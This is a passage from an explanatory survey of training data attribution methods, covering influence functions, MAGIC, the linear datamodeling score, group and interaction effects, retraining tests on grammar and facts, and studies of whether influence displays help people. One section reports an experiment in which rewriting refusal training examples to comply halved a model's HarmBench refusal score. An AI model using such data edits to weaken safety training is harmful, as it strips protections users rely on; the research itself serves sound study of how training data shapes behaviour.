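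Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). They used 150 training images of three digits and 900 test images, which make 135,000 pairs. They trained a small network from ten random starting points and kept five late checkpoints from each run, then repeated this with each training image left out in turn. For each pair, they tested whether the average effect of removing the training image differed from zero.

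The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 in a similar CIFAR-10 experiment. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. When the starting parameters were fixed and only the order of the data changed, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Larger models were noisier, and a vision transformer trained on the same digits averaged 0.79 even with fixed starting parameters.

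These values probably exaggerate the noise, because a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5 if no removal had any effect. The test's measure of variation includes differences caused by the networks' starting parameters, even though each network trained without an image had a counterpart that started from the same parameters. Comparing each network only with its counterpart would remove some of the noise.

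Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging influence scores over several training runs, which made the scores much more stable. Datamodels also describe average behaviour across runs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the average isn't enough, because an average score of 0.1 means something different if the individual scores range from 0.09 to 0.11 than if they range from −0.5 to 0.7. They propose treating each score as a distribution and using attribution only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect is consistent. Such pairs were rare, but they appeared in most of the experiments.

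For the digits, the average scores from influence functions and gradient similarity didn't correlate with the average leave-one-out effects, but the spread of the scores between runs did correlate with the spread of the actual effects. The scores may help identify which effects are stable, even when they don't predict the effects themselves. The exception was the cosine version of gradient similarity, whose small spread was misleading because it varied little between runs even when the actual effects varied a lot.

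### Following one training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the prediction error into a part that a better method could reduce and a part that comes from randomness in training. It removes the randomness by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and everything else that could vary. The scores then estimate how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. Averaging the scores over several seeds estimates how a typical run would change.

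MAGIC gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and calculates how the final model's output would change if each weight changed slightly. It works backwards through every training step, which gives the exact rate of change for that run, whether or not training has converged.

Two training steps of the toy model illustrate this. The model starts at a slope of 0, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the three training gradients. The slope rises to 0.6, then to 0.84. A's gradient contributes 0.20 to the first step and 0.14 to the second. But any extra slope after the first step shrinks to 40% in the second, because the second step's gradients partly cancel it. A's first contribution therefore shrinks to 0.08, and its total effect is 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22.

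This predicts a slope of 0.62 without A. Running the two steps without A gives 0.60. Adding up A's contributions without accounting for the later step, as TracIn does, would predict 0.50.

Working backwards requires the network's state at every step, and storing all of these takes too much space for a long run. MAGIC therefore saves only some states and recomputes the others. The version by Quirke and colleagues saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs roughly 100.

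SOURCE takes less compute. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a few checkpoints. It still accounts for how later training weakens or preserves an example's effect, but less accurately.

Even an exact rate of change predicts removals well only if the output responds smoothly to the weights. In many standard training setups, a tiny change in weight can change the output erratically, and Ilyas and Engstrom say no method that adds up separate scores can work well in that case. Changing the setup slightly often solves the problem, as rounding off the corner did for the support vector machine. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the scores are valid depends on how the model was trained.

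### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure of accuracy for these methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To calculate it for one test example, researchers:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each.
2. Predict the output of each retrained model by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

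They then average the result over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

The toy model has three subsets of two examples. For T1, the influence scores add up to −0.25 for B and C, 0 for A and C, and +0.25 for A and B. The losses after retraining are 0.245, 0.125 and 0.045, so a higher total always goes with a lower loss and the LDS is 1. But the influence function underestimated the effect of removing A by about a third, and a rank correlation doesn't measure errors like this, which leave the order unchanged.

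Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods were no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the resulting changes well.

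Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, an older language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test passages and retrained the model 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | the final model, compressed gradients | 0.18 | 0.21 |

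Judged by the square of the ordinary correlation, the predictions account for about 96% of the variation in retraining outcomes for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE and 9% for EK-FAC. Most visualisations of influence in large language models use methods like SOURCE and EK-FAC, so their scores may not predict the outcome of a particular retraining run well.

The fixed-seed test favours MAGIC because MAGIC follows the exact run that the test repeats, while the other methods don't use the order of the data. The experiments with 0s and 1s suggest that predictions for one seed may fail for another. An LDS computed on large random subsets doesn't directly test the top entry in a ranked list, because hundreds of small effects can determine the result.

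In a more targeted test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens. They then used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that most improved its answers on a biology benchmark, and retrained without them. Loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens.

According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one set of MAGIC scores can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. Each test example requires its own set, which fills one column of an influence matrix, so large matrices and maps still take a lot of computation.

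### Why scores don't add up for groups

Ranked lists and block averages encourage readers to add scores together. The toy model shows how this can go wrong even when the separate effects come from retraining:

| Examples removed | Sum of separate retraining effects on T1's loss | Actual effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | +0.04 | 0 |
| A and B | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| B and C | −0.08 | 0 |

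Removing A and C together leaves only B. The line through B has a slope of 1, so T1's loss doesn't change. A and C change the slope in opposite directions, and their effects cancel.

A and B are partly redundant, because either one keeps the slope above 0 when the other is removed. Removing both lowers the slope to 0 and raises T1's loss by 1. A list of separate effects would show zero for B, although B prevents most of the rise in T1's loss that removing A would otherwise cause.

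Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe a similar case in classification. Two neighbouring points may each seem unimportant because the other keeps the boundary between the classes in place, but removing both moves the boundary a long way.

### Interactions and clusters

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a correction for pairs of examples. If uᵢ is the inverse Hessian times the gradient of training example i, and u is the sum of these vectors over the group, the predicted rise in test loss is

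(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ u + (1/2n²) uᵀ H_test u,

where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence estimates. Expanding the second term gives a contribution for every pair of examples in the group, which is positive if the two examples move the model in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposite directions. For classifiers, similar inputs with the same label usually give a positive contribution, and similar inputs with different labels a negative one.

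For A and C, u is zero, so the correction correctly predicts no change. For A and B, it predicts a rise of 0.10, far below the actual rise of 1. The correction accounts for the curve in T1's loss but still uses the training curvature from before the removal, so it misses how much less the remaining examples constrain the slope once B is gone.

The researchers tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples because these are difficult for the ordinary sum. The method's scores had a higher rank correlation with the results of actual retraining than the ordinary sum did in every case, by up to 0.67.

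They also used the correction to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Across seven tasks, the model's average score was 66.9 with their selection, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with the examples with the highest separate influence scores. In a related test with digits, small selections based on separate scores came from only a few classes. The highest-ranked examples can therefore be a poor training set together, even if each looks useful by itself.

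In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied cancellation within groups by dividing each group into two clusters with different gradients and calculating each cluster's contribution separately. In one group of digits, the clusters had opposite effects on several classes, which the group's total had hidden.

Choi and colleagues then corrected the totals to account for the curvature of the removed examples' losses. Rescaling each group's total as a whole improved R², a measure of how closely the predictions match the correct values. Adjusting the two clusters separately raised it further, from 0.89 to 0.95 for a classifier of dogs and fish and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a CIFAR-10 network. But the correct values came from the proximal Bregman response function, not from retraining, so the results don't show that the adjusted totals predict retraining better. They do support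 using clusters to see information lost in a total.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when people act on influence scores. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score every fine-tuning example by its estimated effect on the probability of abstaining, then selected the 2.5% with the most positive scores and the 2.5% with the most negative.

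For each group, the researchers retrained the model after deleting the examples, after doubling their weight and after rewriting their responses. The rewritten responses were either abstentions or answers where the model should abstain. All runs used the same order of training data, and the researchers made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

Deleting or upweighting the influential examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed the behaviour in the opposite direction from the prediction. Using other weights didn't help. Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects in the intended direction, generally larger than those of rewriting random ones.

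A second experiment, on refusing unsafe requests, gave a similar result for the largest model. On the HarmBench safety test, the original model scored 0.84. Deleting the examples ranked as most supportive of refusal lowered this only to 0.83, while rewriting their responses to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63, so much of the effect came from adding bad responses, regardless of which examples were rewritten. On another safety test, rewriting the top-ranked examples had nearly the same effect as rewriting random ones, with scores of 0.33 and 0.35.

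Influence scores can therefore identify examples that are useful to edit, even when they don't predict the effect of deleting them. Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example doesn't test the original prediction, because the new response produces a different gradient. Deletion may have had so little effect partly because the remaining 97.5% of the data could teach much the same behaviour.

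Deletion can still work, as it did in the biology test above and in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues, where half of each dataset was harmful. The unwanted behaviour there had a large and distinctive source. A ranked list doesn't show whether a new behaviour has such a source, so the effect of deleting the top entries needs a separate test.

### Showing spread and checking groups

Most influence pictures show one score per example from one trained model. A ranked list could show the range of each score across several training runs and how often the example appeared near the top. A heatmap or graph could fade the entries whose sign changes between runs. With ten trained models, this would require ten sets of scores but no retraining for individual examples.

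A narrow range of scores doesn't show that they predict the effects of retraining, because scores such as gradient cosines can be stable when those effects aren't. For the few examples that matter most to a conclusion, it is worth measuring the effect by retraining with several seeds and drawing it beside the estimate. If the picture is about one model, the retraining should keep that model's seed and data order.

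Scores for groups of examples need a separate test, in which a researcher could remove all the highlighted examples together, retrain, and compare the effect with the predicted total and with the effect of removing the same number of random examples. For a block in a matrix or a strip in a graph, the picture could show the helpful and harmful totals separately, so that readers don't mistake a net total near zero for an absence of influence.

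In the wildfire scenario, for example, the histogram suggested that many documents supported the conspiracy theory. Megan could have fine-tuned the model without the top document, without the top twenty, and without twenty random documents, using several seeds for each. If the model gave fewer false answers only when the top twenty were removed, the top document would not have been the whole cause.

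## Whether the displayed examples contain the reason for the prediction

Retraining can show that a training example changed a prediction, but most people looking at a ranked list of examples also want to know whether those examples show the rule the model used. A training sentence can make "The boy hurt himself" more likely because its pronoun agrees with its subject, or because it is about a boy getting hurt. Only the first kind of sentence helps explain why the model prefers "himself" to "herself".

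Suppose a language model has one parameter for a sentence's topic and another for pronoun agreement, and its training loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions. The loss gradient is (3, 1) for "The boy hurt himself" and (3, −1) for "The boy hurt herself".

| Training sentence | Gradient | Influence on "himself" sentence | Influence on "herself" sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
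| The queen taught herself | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The sentence about the knee has three times the influence of the sentence about the queen. The score is correct in that training on the knee sentence would make the test sentence more likely. But it would make the ungrammatical version more likely by just as much, so the knee sentence can't explain the model's choice between the two versions.

Subtracting the scores for the wrong sentence, as described earlier, solves this problem but doesn't remove the effect of features that happen to accompany the rule in the training data. If every training sentence with a correct reflexive pronoun came from a novel, the top of the list would be full of fiction, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model relies on literary style. Concept Influence addresses a related problem by measuring influence on a trait instead of on the exact words of an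 answer.

Direct measurements of the effects of training also show that influential examples need not contain the reason for a prediction. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* reports fine-tuning Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on single sentences about invented things and measuring how the loss on other sentences changed. The changes depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. Training on parts of a causal chain from A to Z made "A causes Z" no more likely than "Z causes A". The model did much better when the same information was in the prompt. An accurate list of influential examples for this kind of fine-tuning would therefore contain sentences with similar words, whether or not they supported the conclusion. However, learning from one sentence at a time may differ from learning from many varied examples.

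### Errors with a known cause

Researchers can check whether the displayed examples contain the reason for a prediction if they created that reason themselves. In the hospital example from the first section, Koh and Liang caused the errors by removing most of the children who had not returned to hospital from the training data. Their model was a logistic regression with 127 features for each patient, including one that marked the patient as a child.

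The first attempt to find the problem, by looking at the model's coefficients, failed because 14 features had larger coefficients than the child feature. But the four children remaining in the training set stood out immediately in the influence scores for a randomly chosen misclassified child.

We would expect this from the inverse Hessian. Only four training patients had the child feature, so very little data constrained its coefficient, as with the parameter v in the earlier example with two curvatures.

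The list alone didn't prove that age was the reason, since the four patients could have had other things in common. Koh and Liang therefore calculated how the scores would change if each child's features changed slightly, and found that the child feature contributed significantly to the scores. Together with the deliberate removal of the other children, this is good evidence that the list contained the reason. The case was also unusually easy, because the model was simple and a single strong cause affected only a few training examples. The planted red square in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* had similar advantages.

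Results can be less clear even when researchers plant the fault. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some training labels and listed the ten most harmful training images for a misclassified test image. All ten had flipped labels when the test image was a handwritten digit, but only three did when it was a chest scan, and the harmful images then included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. The odd scans may have been listed only because they had large gradients, like the outliers that top many lists. They may also have contributed to the error, since the flipped labels need not be the only cause of every mistake.

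### Testing for a shortcut

Han and colleagues suspected that BERT judged whether one sentence implies another by counting shared words, a shortcut they had not planted in the training data. They trained it on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and found the training pairs that most influenced its answers to 30 HANS pairs and 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They then checked whether those training pairs had unusually high word overlap.

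They first tested whether the scores predicted the effect of removing data. Retraining without the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.1 points. The top pairs, as a group, therefore affected the output.

For each test pair, they then fitted the curve

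overlap ≈ a + bs + cs²,

where s is a training pair's influence score, measured in standard deviations from the average. A positive c means that overlap tends to be higher at both ends of the ranking, among supporting and conflicting pairs, than in the middle.

| Test pairs | Average c for word overlap |
|---|---|
| HANS, model answered "entailment" | 0.00328 |
| HANS, model answered "non-entailment" | 0.00330 |
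| Ordinary MultiNLI | 0.00065 |

Han and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the model still recognised the word overlap when it predicted "non-entailment". But the values may also be almost identical because every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so training pairs with high overlap resemble it and might get large scores whichever rule the model applies. If c measured how much the model relied on the shortcut, we might expect it to be lower when the model made the opposite prediction.

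In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took HANS pairs where the first sentence implied the second and negated the second, for example by changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". The average c for word overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the c for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. Most of the shared words remained, so they alone can't explain the fall. The scores reflected a change in how the model processed the pair.

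This still doesn't show that the model used negation as a shortcut. Adding "not" changes the correct answer, so a model that understood the sentences might also depend on training pairs with negation.

Han and colleagues say that finding a shortcut in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it. A more direct test would be to remove the training pairs that have high overlap and are labelled as entailment, then retrain the model. Its answers on HANS could then be compared with those of a model retrained after removing the same number of other pairs.

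### Removing the source and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used removal and retraining to establish where a language model had learned something before testing whether influence scores could find the source. Their experiment had three steps:

1. Find the training sentences with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and set them aside.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
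3. Score the first model's training sentences for each of these items, and count how many of the top ten have the property. This proportion is the top-ten precision.

They studied four grammatical patterns. Each test item consisted of a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. To save computation, they scored a sample of 5 million training sentences for each pattern. They ranked the training sentences by their score for the correct sentence minus their score for the incorrect one.

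These are the results for the largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
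| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The best method, K-FAC, had a precision of 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives. Removing the training sentences barely affected the first pattern, so the 86% is based on only the 69 of 1,000 test pairs that the model got right before the removal and wrong after it.

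The filters that identified the patterns also made mistakes. In a check by hand, the filter for sentences like "There are few cars" found 78% of the real cases. The filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" found 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were correct. Some sentences in the top ten may therefore have been wrongly counted as matching or not matching the pattern.

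Training noise may also explain some of the changes, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the two models in a comparison saw their data in different orders. After the removal of reflexives, 354 test items went from right to wrong, but 103 went from wrong to right. If chance changes are about equally common in both directions, about 100 of the 354 may be unrelated to the missing sentences. Noise is much less of a problem for "There are few cars", where only one item went from wrong to right.

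### Why a word search found every reflexive

Sindlinger and colleagues compared the influence scores with BM25, a text search method based on shared words. BM25 had a precision of 100% for reflexives. It matched the best influence method for questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse than the best method for the other two patterns.

The perfect result for reflexives follows almost automatically from the design of the test. The researchers identified reflexive sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, and the correct and incorrect test sentences differ only in that pronoun. When the researchers subtract the search score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself", the highest scores belong to sentences containing "himself", which all count as hits.

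BM25 is therefore a good way to find sentences with reflexives, but its precision is not evidence of how the model learned to use them, because BM25 would produce the same list for an untrained model. The influence scores do depend on the model, and their precision was generally higher for test items the model had learned than for those it had not. This difference was small for reflexives and for questions like "Which girls ran?".

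Without the subtraction, BM25 did much better on facts, which shows how much the comparison depends on the way the researchers rank the sentences.

### Facts

For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the researchers counted a sentence as a hit if it named both entities. The best top-ten precision was 35% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

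These figures are low but far better than chance. If 100 of 5 million sentences named both entities, a random selection would have an average precision of 0.002%.

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Another 19% mentioned both. Between 4% and 9% expressed the right relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany.

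The model could have learned from these results even though most of them would seem irrelevant to a reader who expects sentences stating the fact. If Paris appears often in the training text, the model may favour "Paris" whenever a question asks for a city. It would then give the right answer because Paris is a common answer, and the sentences naming only Paris would be part of the explanation.

### Missed sources or indirect evidence

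The low precision may mean either that the scores miss the sentences that taught the model, or that they correctly identify indirect evidence, meaning sentences that do not contain the fact or pattern but still help the model learn it.

The experiment with facts can't settle this, because the researchers never firmly established where the model's answers came from. They tested only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly with three different wordings. Accuracy on these facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% after the removal. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, kept 398 and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could make the model less likely to name the city as the capital of the Czech Republic.

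The researchers also removed more than the sentences that counted as hits. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed those that named it without the other entity. Retraining therefore doesn't show that the model learned these facts from sentences naming both entities. Some of the 66% may have come from the removed text and still counted as misses.

The evidence about grammar is better. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ten sentences that lacked the full target pattern contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains a pronoun that agrees with its subject, and a sentence with any negation might help the model learn when to use "anymore". Many ordinary sentences also contain "his" or "not", so this result would be more convincing if it were compared with the proportion of partial matches in a random sample.

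In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the 60,000 most influential training sentences for each of 15 grammatical patterns. Most of these sentences were indirect evidence, although direct evidence was more common among them than in the whole corpus. Removing influential indirect sentences and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

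The indirect sentences were also less similar in wording to the test sentences than the direct ones were for 14 of the 15 patterns, and BM25 similarity didn't explain their influence. The scores therefore seem to find useful indirect evidence that a word search would miss. But tens of thousands of sentences were removed together, so the result doesn't show that any particular sentence in a top-ten list mattered. Some of the sentences counted as indirect may also have been direct evidence that the filters missed.

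Models don't always learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues put invented words into training sentences. The models learned from direct examples of a pattern but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Accuracy on reflexives fell to chance when the researchers removed the sentences containing them, yet only three in ten of the top-ranked sentences contained a reflexive. Many of the others may have had a real effect, but the ranking still placed them above many sentences that did contain reflexives. This share was higher in models trained on less text, which could mean that models trained on more text learn from a wider range of related sentences, or that their scores are less accurate.

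These results also suggest that Han and colleagues' "necessary" condition is too strong. A rule can be essential to a prediction even if few of the top examples show it, so the rule's absence from a short list is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

### How far the methods agree

If several methods produced the same list, it would at least not be an accident of one formula. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families:

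| Family | What it compares | Uses the model being explained? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | how the examples would change the parameters | yes |
| Internal states | activations or attention patterns | yes |
| Embeddings | representations from a separate model | no |
| Word overlap | the words in the text | no |

Researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents. Rankings from methods in the same family agreed moderately at best, except for the two embedding methods, which agreed more closely. The gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated.

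In a second test, Schoenegger and Roth checked how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. These two may agree because both compare the texts without using the model being explained, so their agreement isn't evidence that they found what influenced the model.

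The results for gradient similarity and influence functions are puzzling because accuracy on pairs was high but there was almost no correlation between the full rankings. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on individual comparisons but not on the whole dataset. However, one of their correlation measures, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two methods ordered 75% of pairs the same way, τ would be 0.5, not close to zero.

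A more likely explanation is that the prediction rule could reverse a ranking. The researchers fitted the rule separately for each test example, so it would treat two exactly opposite rankings as perfectly predictable from each other. The two methods may rank documents in the same order for some test examples and in the opposite order for others. In a ranked list, some examples shown as supporting under one method would then be shown as conflicting under the other.

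Schoenegger and Roth also compared the top five documents from four of the methods. BM25 often matched repeated template text, such as instructions to adopt a persona. The methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings more often matched the form of the answer or the type of task. They sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when a model's knowledge ends, although the topics were unrelated. Each of these similarities could be a clue to what the model learned, or an irrelevant feature the documents happened to share.

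When methods disagree, they need to be tested on a prediction whose source is known, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right. In the controlled grammar test, K-FAC's top ten for "Which girls ran?" contained the pattern 50% of the time, compared with 15% for TrackStar on the same model. A reader who saw only the TrackStar list might have concluded that the model had learned the pattern from something else.

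### From the training data to the computation

Even if retraining confirmed every score in a list, the list would not show how the network computes an output from an input.

We can see this by replacing θ in the toy model with two parameters, so that the prediction is (θ₁ + θ₂)x. Training on A, B and C makes the sum equal to 1 but doesn't determine the individual values. One trained network might have values of 1 and 0, and another might have 0.5 and 0.5. Removing A and retraining lowers the sum to 0.8 in both. The other leave-one-out effects are also the same, so even a perfect influence matrix could not distinguish the two networks. But if we set θ₁ to zero without retraining, the first network predicts 0 for T1 and the second predicts 0.5.

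Influence pictures can reveal some differences in how models work. Koh and Liang's plots for the fish showed that two models could reach the same correct answer while depending on different training images. But the toy networks show that the pictures can miss other differences. Han and colleagues similarly note that influence functions don't directly show which interactions between words led to a prediction.

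*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats the training data and the computation as separate parts of an explanation. Its model, Steerling-8B, links an output to the relevant input words, concepts inside the model, and training text. The concepts have their own layer, where their contributions add up exactly to the scores for the possible next words. A user can test the computation directly by suppressing a concept and seeing whether the output changes.

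To link the displayed examples to the network's computation, researchers would need to combine two tests. For reflexive pronouns, they could first find the part of the network that tracks the subject's gender and check that disabling it makes the model confuse "himself" and "herself". They could then retrain the network without the top-ranked sentences and see whether that part still develops.

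## Whether these pictures help people understand a model

An influence picture can be accurate without helping the person looking at it. One test of understanding is simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's output for new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways to measure it. In forward simulation, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output for others. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Both tests compare people's accuracy before and after they see explanations.

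Someone might conclude from a ranked list that a model relies on shared words. They should then expect the model to classify "The doctors visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctors". If they can't make predictions like this, they haven't learned much about the model from the list.

### A second model in place of a person

The simulator experiment by Guo and colleagues applies this idea without human participants:

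1. Train a model on the task.
2. Replace the labels in the training data with this model's predictions, and train a second model, the simulator, on the result.
3. Choose a test example and find the training examples that most influence the first model's loss on it.
4. Fine-tune the simulator on influential examples, using their true labels.
5. Check whether the simulator now predicts the first model's output for that test example better than it does after fine-tuning on random examples.

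Influential examples generally changed the simulator's loss more than random ones did. Whether helpful or harmful examples improved the simulator's imitation of the first model depended on whether that model's prediction was right. Guo and colleagues averaged the results over ten fine-tuning examples and tried several learning rates. They conclude that influential examples can serve as explanations.

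This is weak evidence about people. An influence score estimates how extra training on an example would change the test loss, and fine-tuning the simulator is extra training. If the simulator resembles the first model, it should improve whenever the scores are roughly right. The experiment also measures improvement on the same test example used to choose the training examples, whereas simulatability is about new inputs.

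People also learn from examples differently from the simulator. In the toy model, suppose the simulator has a slope of 0.9, so it predicts 0.9 for T1, while the real model predicts 1. One training step on A, with a step size of 0.1, raises the simulator's slope to 1.01, which nearly matches the real model. But a person who sees only A, with its input of 1 and label of 2, would probably guess that the model predicts 2.

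A simulator can learn from details that people can't see. Koh and Liang flipped many predictions by changing training images in ways that someone comparing the images would not have noticed.

*I-CEE* (2023) describes a better version of the test. A simulated user retrains on selected images labelled with the target model's outputs, then predicts that model's outputs for a whole test set. This measures performance on new inputs, but the simulated user is still a model.

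Language models are a more recent substitute for human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) argues that a language model may rank explanations in the same order as people even if its scores are wrong. The order stays the same if the model's errors for two explanations differ by less than the gap between people's scores. Suppose people predict a classifier's output correctly 60% of the time with influential examples and 58% with random ones. A language model that scores 10 points too high on both keeps the same order. If it scores 5 points too high on the first and 10 on the second, it gets 65% and 68%, and the order reverses.

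Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the results of an earlier experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals edited training data and retrained a classifier. The professionals used a dashboard about the data, one about the classifier's features and rules, or a combination of both, and the combination worked best. Twelve of the language models tended to rank the dashboards in line with the human results, but the agreement was clearly above zero for only five. The data dashboard showed statistics and quality problems, not influence scores, so even close agreement would not have shown that influence pictures help.

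### What practitioners asked for

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning in healthcare, human resources, telecommunications and other fields. Six developed models and four used them, and none had heard of training data attribution.

The developers spent much of their time preparing data and wanted help finding faults in it. They were interested in mislabelled examples, unusual examples and those near the boundary between classes. One developer doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset.

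The users had different priorities. Chatbot users wanted training examples that gave them more information or helped them ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's, to judge how far to trust the model. But the doctor had little time to look at explanations and called a back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic". A search for similar cases might serve the doctor better than influence scores.

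Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, report the same ten interviews and add a survey of 31 people with experience of developing models. Participants worked with a mock-up of a debugging tool in two imaginary jobs, one at a company with a bird identification app and one at a company with a credit scoring app. In each, they saw a wrong prediction and chose which information about the training data would best help them understand it. They could set three things:

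| Setting | Choices across both jobs |
|---|---|
| Change to the training data | more weight 39%, removal 38%, new label 23% |
| Measure of the effect | loss 48%, probability of the true class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| Number of training examples | ten 64%, three to nine 36%, one or two 0% |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. Ten was the maximum, so some participants may have wanted more. Participants said a group gave a better overview of the error and let them check their own ideas about its cause, though some wanted to keep the group manageable. Nobody chose the change in loss from removing a single example, which is the leave-one-out effect that most influence methods try to estimate.

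Participants often chose a change based on what they thought had gone wrong. For instance, those who suspected that the training images lacked variety often wanted to add new ones. Some also pointed out that one wrong prediction may be part of a wider problem, and wanted to trace similar errors as a group, which is possible with clusters of influence embeddings.

The survey measured participants' preferences, not whether they could find or fix the cause of an error. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations didn't indicate how much the explanations helped them predict a model's output on an altered input. People rated one combined explanation among the best, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

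### Experiments with people

Most evidence for visual tools comes from demonstrations. The wildfire scenario for LLM Attributor was invented, and the experts who tested Reweighter had helped to develop it. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) surveyed 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning and found that such limits are common. Only 15 described an expert acting on something they had learned from the tool, and over 60% gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved a model or its development.

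Controlled experiments in which people use influence scores are rare, and the two clearest, from 2021 and 2022, had discouraging results for plain lists.

In the first, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), researchers planted words in film reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns indicated the label in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing and machine learning then looked at reviews the model had misclassified and tried to identify the planted words. Each student did three tasks, each with a different display, and could type in new reviews to see the model's response.

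| Display | Planted words identified | Average number of model queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Test review with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
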